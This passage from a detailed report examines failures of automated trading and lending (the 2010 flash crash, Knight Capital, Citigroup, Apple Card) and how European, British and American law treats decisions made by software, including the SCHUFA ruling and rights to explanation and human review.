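Live results take a long time to become convincing. The t-statistic for a steady strategy is roughly its ratio of alpha to volatility multiplied by the square root of the number of years. The systematic macro funds in Harvey and colleagues' study had a ratio of 0.44, so more than 18 years of data gives a t-statistic of only about 1.9. An AI agent with twice that ratio would need a little over five years to reach 2. After three months, its expected t-statistic would be about 0.4, far too low to distinguish skill from luck. By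 then its developer would probably have replaced the underlying model several times, and after each replacement the earlier results might no longer apply.

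## Investigations of particular failures

Staff at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022 had the power to stop a flood of mistaken orders from the moment it began. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop its orders and Citigroup about 14, mainly because nobody understood what the software was doing. Official investigations can reconstruct such episodes almost minute by minute, which isn't possible from loan and fund records. But regulators investigate only the days when something went badly wrong, so these cases can't show how often automation fails.

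### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and at the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), treats one sale as central. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which other researchers name as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total.

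Software set the pace of a sale that people had decided to make. According to the summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company could choose "how much human judgment" to involve by hiring an intermediary, entering the orders by hand or using an algorithm. It chose an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

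Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume in a minute reaches 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, although no new investor wants to hold them. Similarly, in 14 seconds just after 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

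At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) explains that the pause is meant to prevent a cascade of automatic sell orders from pushing the price outside a set range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

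People had more to decide in the second crisis, which affected individual shares. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual shares. With so few buyers and sellers remaining, some trades took place at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

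Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution, but together the pauses removed the buyers the market needed. People also had to take back control at the hardest moment, a problem Bainbridge had warned about in industrial plants.

### How much one sale explains

The data company Nanex disputed how much weight the regulators gave to the large sale. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports Nanex's findings that the algorithm never took liquidity, which means accepting a price that another trader is already offering, and that most of the selling came after the market had reached its low. Kirilenko and colleagues contrast this with a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed itself and found that half the sell orders were market orders. A market order accepts the best price available, so the better evidence on this point is against Nanex.

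Nanex's point about timing agrees with the official figures. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000, or 53 per cent, during the last moments of the fall and the recovery. But its earlier sales were still large. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, sales would have been about 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 bought. That calculation assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, which is doubtful.

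Kirilenko and his colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and the accounts behind each one. The combined holdings of the traders who buy and sell within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so these traders could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long. The relationship between prices and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the three days before. A supervisor looking for a malfunctioning program might therefore have found none. The selling algorithm also followed its instructions, which were badly chosen.

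In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the full list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements, and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. The data better fitted the regulators' explanation that the cause was a large sale in an already unsettled market.

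Aldrich and his colleagues were cautious, because researchers cannot inspect the programs that were trading that day or run the day again. They also found a competing explanation for the recovery. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later, and prices began to recover around the time the data feed started marking these reports as late. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so the pause may have caused only part of the recovery.

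In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that the crash had "no one culprit". The staff report did not name the fund company and, because it only reported findings, penalised nobody. The authorities did punish Sarao, who pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, although his orders probably did not cause the crash.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

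Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because it accidentally ran code it had stopped using nine years earlier. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its router, which automatically split customers' orders into pieces, kept sending pieces after the exchanges had already filled the orders.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault to several small decisions. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody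 checked the work. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

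Staff received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and its updates fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source a position had come from.

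Knight could have disconnected the router, but it had no written guidance on when to do so. Technicians had the authority to intervene and tried to repair the router while it was still trading, but they misdiagnosed the problem. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

Knight could have switched the router off without first diagnosing the fault. A needless shutdown would have delayed customers' orders and might have lost Knight some business. But the fault lost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute, so looking for the cause with the router running made sense only if a shutdown would have been extremely expensive.

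Knight had already had a similar accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule. NYU's enforcement database entry, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, also lists a censure, a cease-and-desist order and an independent consultant. The order was against only the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

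### Citigroup on 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the software issued hundreds of warnings and a person overrode them. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of an index instead of as an amount of money. At nearly $7,700 a unit, this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

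The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. The field for the basket's value therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value did not help, because it showed only that the market data was missing. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

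An algorithm began selling the basket in small pieces, which it had scheduled over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10. The $444 billion divides up as follows:

| What happened | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
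| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The controls and the slow schedule kept more than 99 per cent of the basket from being sold. The $1.4 billion that sold was about 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

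The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion a stock, and the average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

Three teams could have noticed the error before the trader did. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within seconds but did not escalate them. When the market fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a third team's system had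 filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader noticed at 9:07 that a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares where there should have been a bet in favour. Cancelling the basket took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Both regulators addressed their notices to the firm, not the trader, so at least in their penalties they did not blame the nearest person in the way Elish describes. The PRA considered the failings especially serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one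 at a time and never tested how an order moved through all of them. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules.

A hard block is a directive decision device that can only refuse, and Citigroup needed a better one. But it also needed the trader, who was the only person to work out what had happened. A firm can use both a hard block and the trader's judgment by letting traders cancel any order but not exceed a limit. This works in trading because a refusal usually only delays an order briefly while someone checks it. The same arrangement would be much harder to justify in lending, where a mistaken refusal harms the applicant.

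### Trading limits, kill functions and the law

Pre-trade limits stop an order before it reaches the market if its price, its size or the firm's total exposure is too large. A kill function cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Knight had position limits, but it had not linked them to the router, so exceeding one did not stop any orders. It also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have required no judgment about the market, since 212 orders had gone in and millions were coming out.

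In the United States, the main requirement is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted six months after the flash crash. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule was still in force in 2025, when FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, covered it in its annual oversight report.

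Knight's staff assessed the firm against the rule in 2011 and concluded that it complied. They mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked, so they did not discover the ones that were missing. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule requires, and the SEC found that he had not noticed the difference.

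The European Union's rules, set out in a 2014 directive, MiFID II, and a more detailed regulation, have applied since January 2018. They require pre-trade limits on price, value and volume, a kill function, and real-time monitoring that produces alerts within five seconds. Britain kept similar requirements after leaving the EU, and the FCA and PRA enforced them against Citigroup. All 284 large-order alerts in that case appeared within about six seconds, so speed was not the problem. The rules define algorithmic trading broadly enough to include cases like Citigroup's, in which a person chooses the trade and software determines the timing and size of each piece.

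These controls would probably not have prevented the flash crash. The fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, so a limit designed to catch mistakes might have let the sale through. Exchanges can act on the whole market, as one did with the five-second pause. Soon after the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. Exchanges later replaced this with moving price bands that block trades outside a set range, an approach the 2010 report had suggested. A halt across the market stops buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm that pauses on its own leaves the others with one fewer buyer, which was one of the problems that afternoon.

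### The Apple Card complaints

The Apple Card inquiry concerned credit decisions that the software seems to have made correctly but the bank explained badly. Goldman Sachs issued the card and used software to decide whom to approve and how much each person could borrow. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples described similar differences.

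The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through a neutral rule with unequal effects. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit records. For example, a husband may have a mortgage and two credit cards in his own name, while his wife is an additional cardholder on one of his cards. Even if they share an income and a home, a lender sees a long record of repayment for him and a thin one for her.

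When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could identify the reasons for each decision, such as a credit score, existing debts or missed payments. Customers had found it much harder to get an explanation. The department considered the decisions lawful, but criticised the customer service and the lack of transparency, which had weakened trust in those decisions. Staff who can't explain a result also can't tell a customer whether her record contains an error she could correct.

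Bank staff could change the limits. Hansson reported that his wife's limit rose to match his after his complaint spread, and the bank offered to reconsider other customers' limits if they asked. An override that depends on publicity is of little use to most customers. The department took about 16 months to publish its findings and did not fine Apple or the bank because it found no breach of fair lending law.

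The finding is stronger evidence about discrimination than the couples' stories because it covers many applicants and takes account of their credit records. Like the mortgage records, though, it does not show that the credit records themselves were fair.

### Enforcement in 2025

In January 2025 the SEC announced that Two Sigma, an investment firm that relies heavily on computer models, would pay $90 million in penalties. By March 2019 its employees knew of weaknesses in the models that could harm clients' returns, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made. Anyone who carried out those models' trades as instructed would have been carrying out that employee's hidden decisions. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts affected.

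In July the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that until 2023 the company automatically refused some applicants because of immigration status. The attorney general also alleged that both these decisions and the reasons Earnest gave to the people it refused were unlawful. The Apple Card inquiry had also found poor explanations, but it found the decisions lawful.

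## When the law treats a decision as the machine's

A European bank needs a specific legal ground to let software refuse a loan without anyone weighing the result. An American bank needs no such ground, as long as it does not discriminate and tells the applicant the main reasons for the refusal. European law therefore has to settle who or what made a decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a refusal can count as the decision of a credit agency's software, even though the agency does not lend and a bank sends the letter.

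### The ban in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing.

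Article 22 is worded as a right, but it works as a ban, because a firm can breach it even if the applicant never objects. A firm may still make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

None of these fits lending well. European regulators read "necessary" strictly, so a bank that could have underwriters decide may struggle to show that it needs software to do so. The data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that consent must be freely given, and that an applicant who withholds it will probably lose the chance of a loan.

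A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply and the applicant loses these rights, so a bank has a reason to add a human signature to each refusal. In 2017, European data protection authorities issued guidelines under which human involvement must be more than a token review and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who has to sign whatever the software determines has no such authority. On the authorities' reading, a decision can therefore be solely automated in law even though a person handled every file.

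Article 22 protects only people, so a sole trader can use it when software rejects their loan application, but a company cannot. It also does not apply to how a fund routes its share orders.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to pay what they owe and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong.

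SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

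In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU examined three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability of payment. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court relied here on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

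The court checked for human involvement at SCHUFA, which produced the score, rather than at the bank that used it. So if the score usually determines the outcome, it still falls under Article 22 even when a loan officer reads it and signs the refusal.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information required for automated decisions. The bank might have to provide it, but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Lenders could then weaken applicants' rights by buying scores from another company.

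The court therefore held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The ruling meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions to score people lawfully. It did not give OQ her loan. The Wiesbaden judges thought only a German provision on scoring could supply an exception, but doubted that it did, because it regulates how firms use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to them. Boardman and Lölfing think a firm could also argue that the contract exception applies because the lender needs the score to conclude the loan.

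The ruling also splits the remedy between the credit agency and the bank, so an applicant may have to persuade both. An employee at the agency can correct a false debt and recalculate the score, but only the bank can make the loan, and it cannot explain the score.

### How strongly a lender has to rely on the score

The court gave no percentage. Suppose three lenders each receive 200 applications with scores below the level they treat as sufficient:

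| Share of low scorers refused | Refused | Approved | Is the score itself a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 2 | Very probably, because these are close to the facts in SCHUFA |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | Unclear |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Probably not, unless the lender refuses some of the group automatically |

The legal test is whether the lender draws strongly on the score, and elsewhere in the judgment the court speaks of a "determining role". The phrase "almost all" comes from the finding of fact, so a lender that refuses 80 per cent of low scorers could still meet the test. Whether it does depends on how many applicants with sufficient scores it also refuses. The score appears to matter a great deal if the lender refuses only 5 per cent of them, but if it refuses 70 per cent, most low scorers would probably have been refused anyway. The court did not make this comparison, but a national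 court would need to make it to find out how much the score mattered.

The average at the 50 per cent lender may hide two different practices. Its software might refuse the 100 lowest scorers automatically and send the other 100 to an underwriter, who approves them all. The score alone would then decide the outcome for the first group. Article 22 protects individuals, so it would make sense to look at how the lender treats applicants like the one who complained, but the court did not say whether to do so.

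Even the 99 per cent lender may have a defence if it can produce records showing that its underwriters reached the same answers before they saw the score. Neither its refusal rate nor a low override rate can settle whether the decision was the machine's.

Writing in Verfassungsblog, Genicot mainly objects that a score's legal status now depends on what the buyer does with it. An agency could sell the same score to the 99 per cent lender and the 50 per cent lender, and it would have made a decision about the applicant only in the first case. Yet the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and at that point it cannot know who will buy the score. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision.

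Boardman and Lölfing want a narrower reading of the ruling. They question the court's premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually bar lenders from deciding on the score alone, and they think many scoring services therefore fall outside the ruling. But a contract shows only what a lender has promised. If the lender still refuses 198 of 200 low scorers, the promise has had little effect, and a refused applicant is in the same position as OQ.

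The court also said little about banks that calculate their own scores. The gap it wanted to close arises only when one firm knows how the score works and another refuses the loan. A bank that does both can explain its refusal. If a clerk signs that refusal, whether Article 22 still applies depends on the authorities' "token review" guideline, which the court did not have to consider.

### What an explanation has to contain

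Calling the score a decision gave applicants a right to information about its logic but did not establish how much they could ask for, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract answered that question. The operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she could not learn from the score alone why she had been refused.

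An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide. According to the CJEU's press release on its ruling of 27 February 2025, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help.

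This is useful to the applicant whose estimated default risk was 6.3 per cent, above the cutoff of 6. Suppose the bank tells her that a payment recorded as missed in March raised the estimate by 0.5 points, and that at 5.8 she would have got the loan. If she did make that payment, she knows which record to dispute. A printout of 200 variables and their weights might contain the same fact, but she would be unlikely to find it.

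Explanations of this kind give the firm some choice over what to mention. A slightly higher income or a smaller loan might also have brought her under the cutoff, and the bank could mention only the change that reflects best on its model. The bank also needs to have kept the version of the model it used that day, for the reason Han gave.

Firms may no longer withhold the information just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

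### Fines for unexplained refusals

German data protection authorities have fined firms for poorly explaining automated credit card refusals. In May 2023 Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000. Its software had rejected an online application from a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income, and when he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about scoring. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined another financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining why its software had refused cards to several customers with good credit. The fines did not establish a general ban on automating such refusals.

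A case outside finance led to a far larger penalty. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber's automated systems deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and that the company did not properly inform them or give them an adequate chance to challenge this. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a large bank risks a much larger fine than the German cases suggest.

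Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. Whether that is enough depends on what those people can do. In an earlier case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in several deactivations.

### New European rules for lenders

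The EU's new consumer credit directive, Directive 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026, makes it less important whether a person or a machine decided. Article 18 gives a borrower rights whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

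If a lender used automated processing and refuses her, it must tell her so, and must also tell her that she has a right to a human assessment and how to contest the result. All three lenders in the example would have these duties, including the one that refuses only half its low scorers. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It leaves the review to the lender. Because it works through national laws, procedures may differ between countries.

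The AI Act regulates the system instead of the individual refusal. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk, except when the AI is used to detect fraud. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the AI part of that package was adopted on 29 June 2026.

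Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to decide each application. A card issuer could let software refuse applicants on its own while staff monitor the results and intervene when something looks wrong, but the issuer would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

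The two laws also cover different machines. The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. A program that rejects every applicant who earns less than €20,000 would fall outside the AI Act, but it could still make the kind of decision that Article 22 restricts. Trading algorithms are not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

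In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which firms may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This second change would remove the main obstacle for lenders, which is that underwriters could make the decisions instead.

The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also seemed unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to drop the change. A later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification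 of GDPR*.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes on research, cookies and data breach reporting, among others, but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will start once it has agreed its own position, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

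### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already reversed the default, and firms there may now make significant decisions by software alone, although restrictions remain where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change by replacing the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which Rijo reports took effect on 5 February 2026. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

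The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that the EU has mostly left to guidelines. When a firm judges whether human involvement is meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. The Act sets no percentage or minimum review time, but ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

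Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had described good human review in its guidance on AI. It said reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An underwriter who has two minutes per file would probably fail most of this test, even if she is allowed to overrule the software.

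The British approach gives banks much less reason to claim that a person made a decision. In the EU, a bank that admits its software decides has to find an exception to a ban, so it has good reason to argue that its clerks are involved. A British bank that admits the same usually only has to offer the safeguards, though it would still save some work by calling the decision human. Banks should therefore find it easier in Britain to report honestly how much their software decides, but they can also automate more there.

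### American law asks for reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to credit refusals whether a person or a machine made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

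The regulation's official commentary explicitly treats people and software alike. The reasons given for a decision must be factors that the scoring system actually scored or that the loan officer actually reviewed, depending on which made the decision. Businesses also have rights under the regulation, although larger ones have to request the reasons.

Unlike the SCHUFA ruling, American law does not treat the credit agency as the decision-maker. If a lender refuses someone partly because of her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and to state that the agency did not make the decision. The applicant can also get her score, the key factors that lowered it and a free copy of her report, and she can dispute errors with the agency. In Verfassungsblog, Genicot suggests this law as a possible model for Europe, since an agency's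 duty to disclose scores does not depend on what a lender does with them.

The reason a US lender gives for refusing credit can still be less useful than the kind of explanation the CJEU described. "Length of credit history" is specific enough to satisfy Regulation B, but it doesn't tell an applicant whether another six months would have been enough. Regulation B also gives her no right to have a person review the decision.

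In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed substantial changes to its provisions on discrimination. The bureau wanted to stop treating a neutral rule as unlawful just because it has unequal effects, which would matter a great deal for credit models. It did not propose to end the duty to give reasons.

In some American states, the law does depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. California's rules on automated decisions, which Rijo notes apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in lending. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Much bank lending will fall outside these rules, however, because California's privacy law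 exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that included a right to appeal adverse lending decisions by high-risk AI, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, lawmakers postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June.

The same refused credit card shows how much depends on the person who signs. In the first case, a clerk signs the refusal and cannot change it. In the second, an underwriter weighs the whole file and makes the decision herself:

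| Law | Clerk signs | Underwriter decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The bank needs an exception and must offer the safeguards | It does not cover her refusal, but may cover an outside score on which she drew strongly |
| EU consumer credit directive | Explanation and review on request | The same, if the assessment involved automated processing |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Allowed, with safeguards | No safeguards required |
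| US Regulation B | Specific reasons | Specific reasons |

### Human review as a formality

Critics of these rights doubt that human review changes much. The reviewer usually sees the score and the data that produced it, and works for the firm that chose the model. In Green and Chen's experiments, people were poor at telling a model's good predictions from its bad ones. If reviewers mostly confirm the original decision, the review does little for the applicant and lets the bank blame the reviewer for mistakes, which is the danger Elish described.

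This criticism is strong when a bank has staff sign every refusal, but weaker when the review starts with a complaint, because the applicant may bring facts the software did not have. She may know that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, or that her employer has corrected a payslip. The reviewer then has a specific claim to check instead of having to guess which of thousands of scores is wrong.

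Reviewing only the refusals that people complain about can take much less work than signing off every refusal. Suppose a bank's software refuses 100,000 card applicants a year, including 2,000 because of false data. If 10 per cent of those 2,000 complain and 1 per cent of the others do, the bank receives 1,180 complaints, 200 of them about real errors. Spending an hour on each complaint would take 1,180 hours, while spending two minutes on each refusal would take about 3,300. Suppose reviewers then correct 150 of the 200 errors. A routine sign-off might easily correct fewer, since the signer would have no way of knowing the data were false.

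That still leaves 1,850 people whom the bank wrongly refused, most of whom never complained. Some would not have known that they could, and others would not have known that the data were wrong, so the right to contest a decision depends heavily on the quality of the explanation. People with little time or a poor command of the language are probably the least likely to use either right.

A bank can help some of the people who were wrongly refused but never complained by tracing each error it corrects to its source. If 40 of 150 corrections came from one faulty feed of court records, the bank can search its other refusals for the same fault. It can also check a random sample of uncontested refusals to estimate how many errors complaints miss. A reviewer who may correct only the case in front of her can do neither, so someone with authority over the data and the model has to see the results.

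## Supervisory rules: who answers for the decision inside a firm

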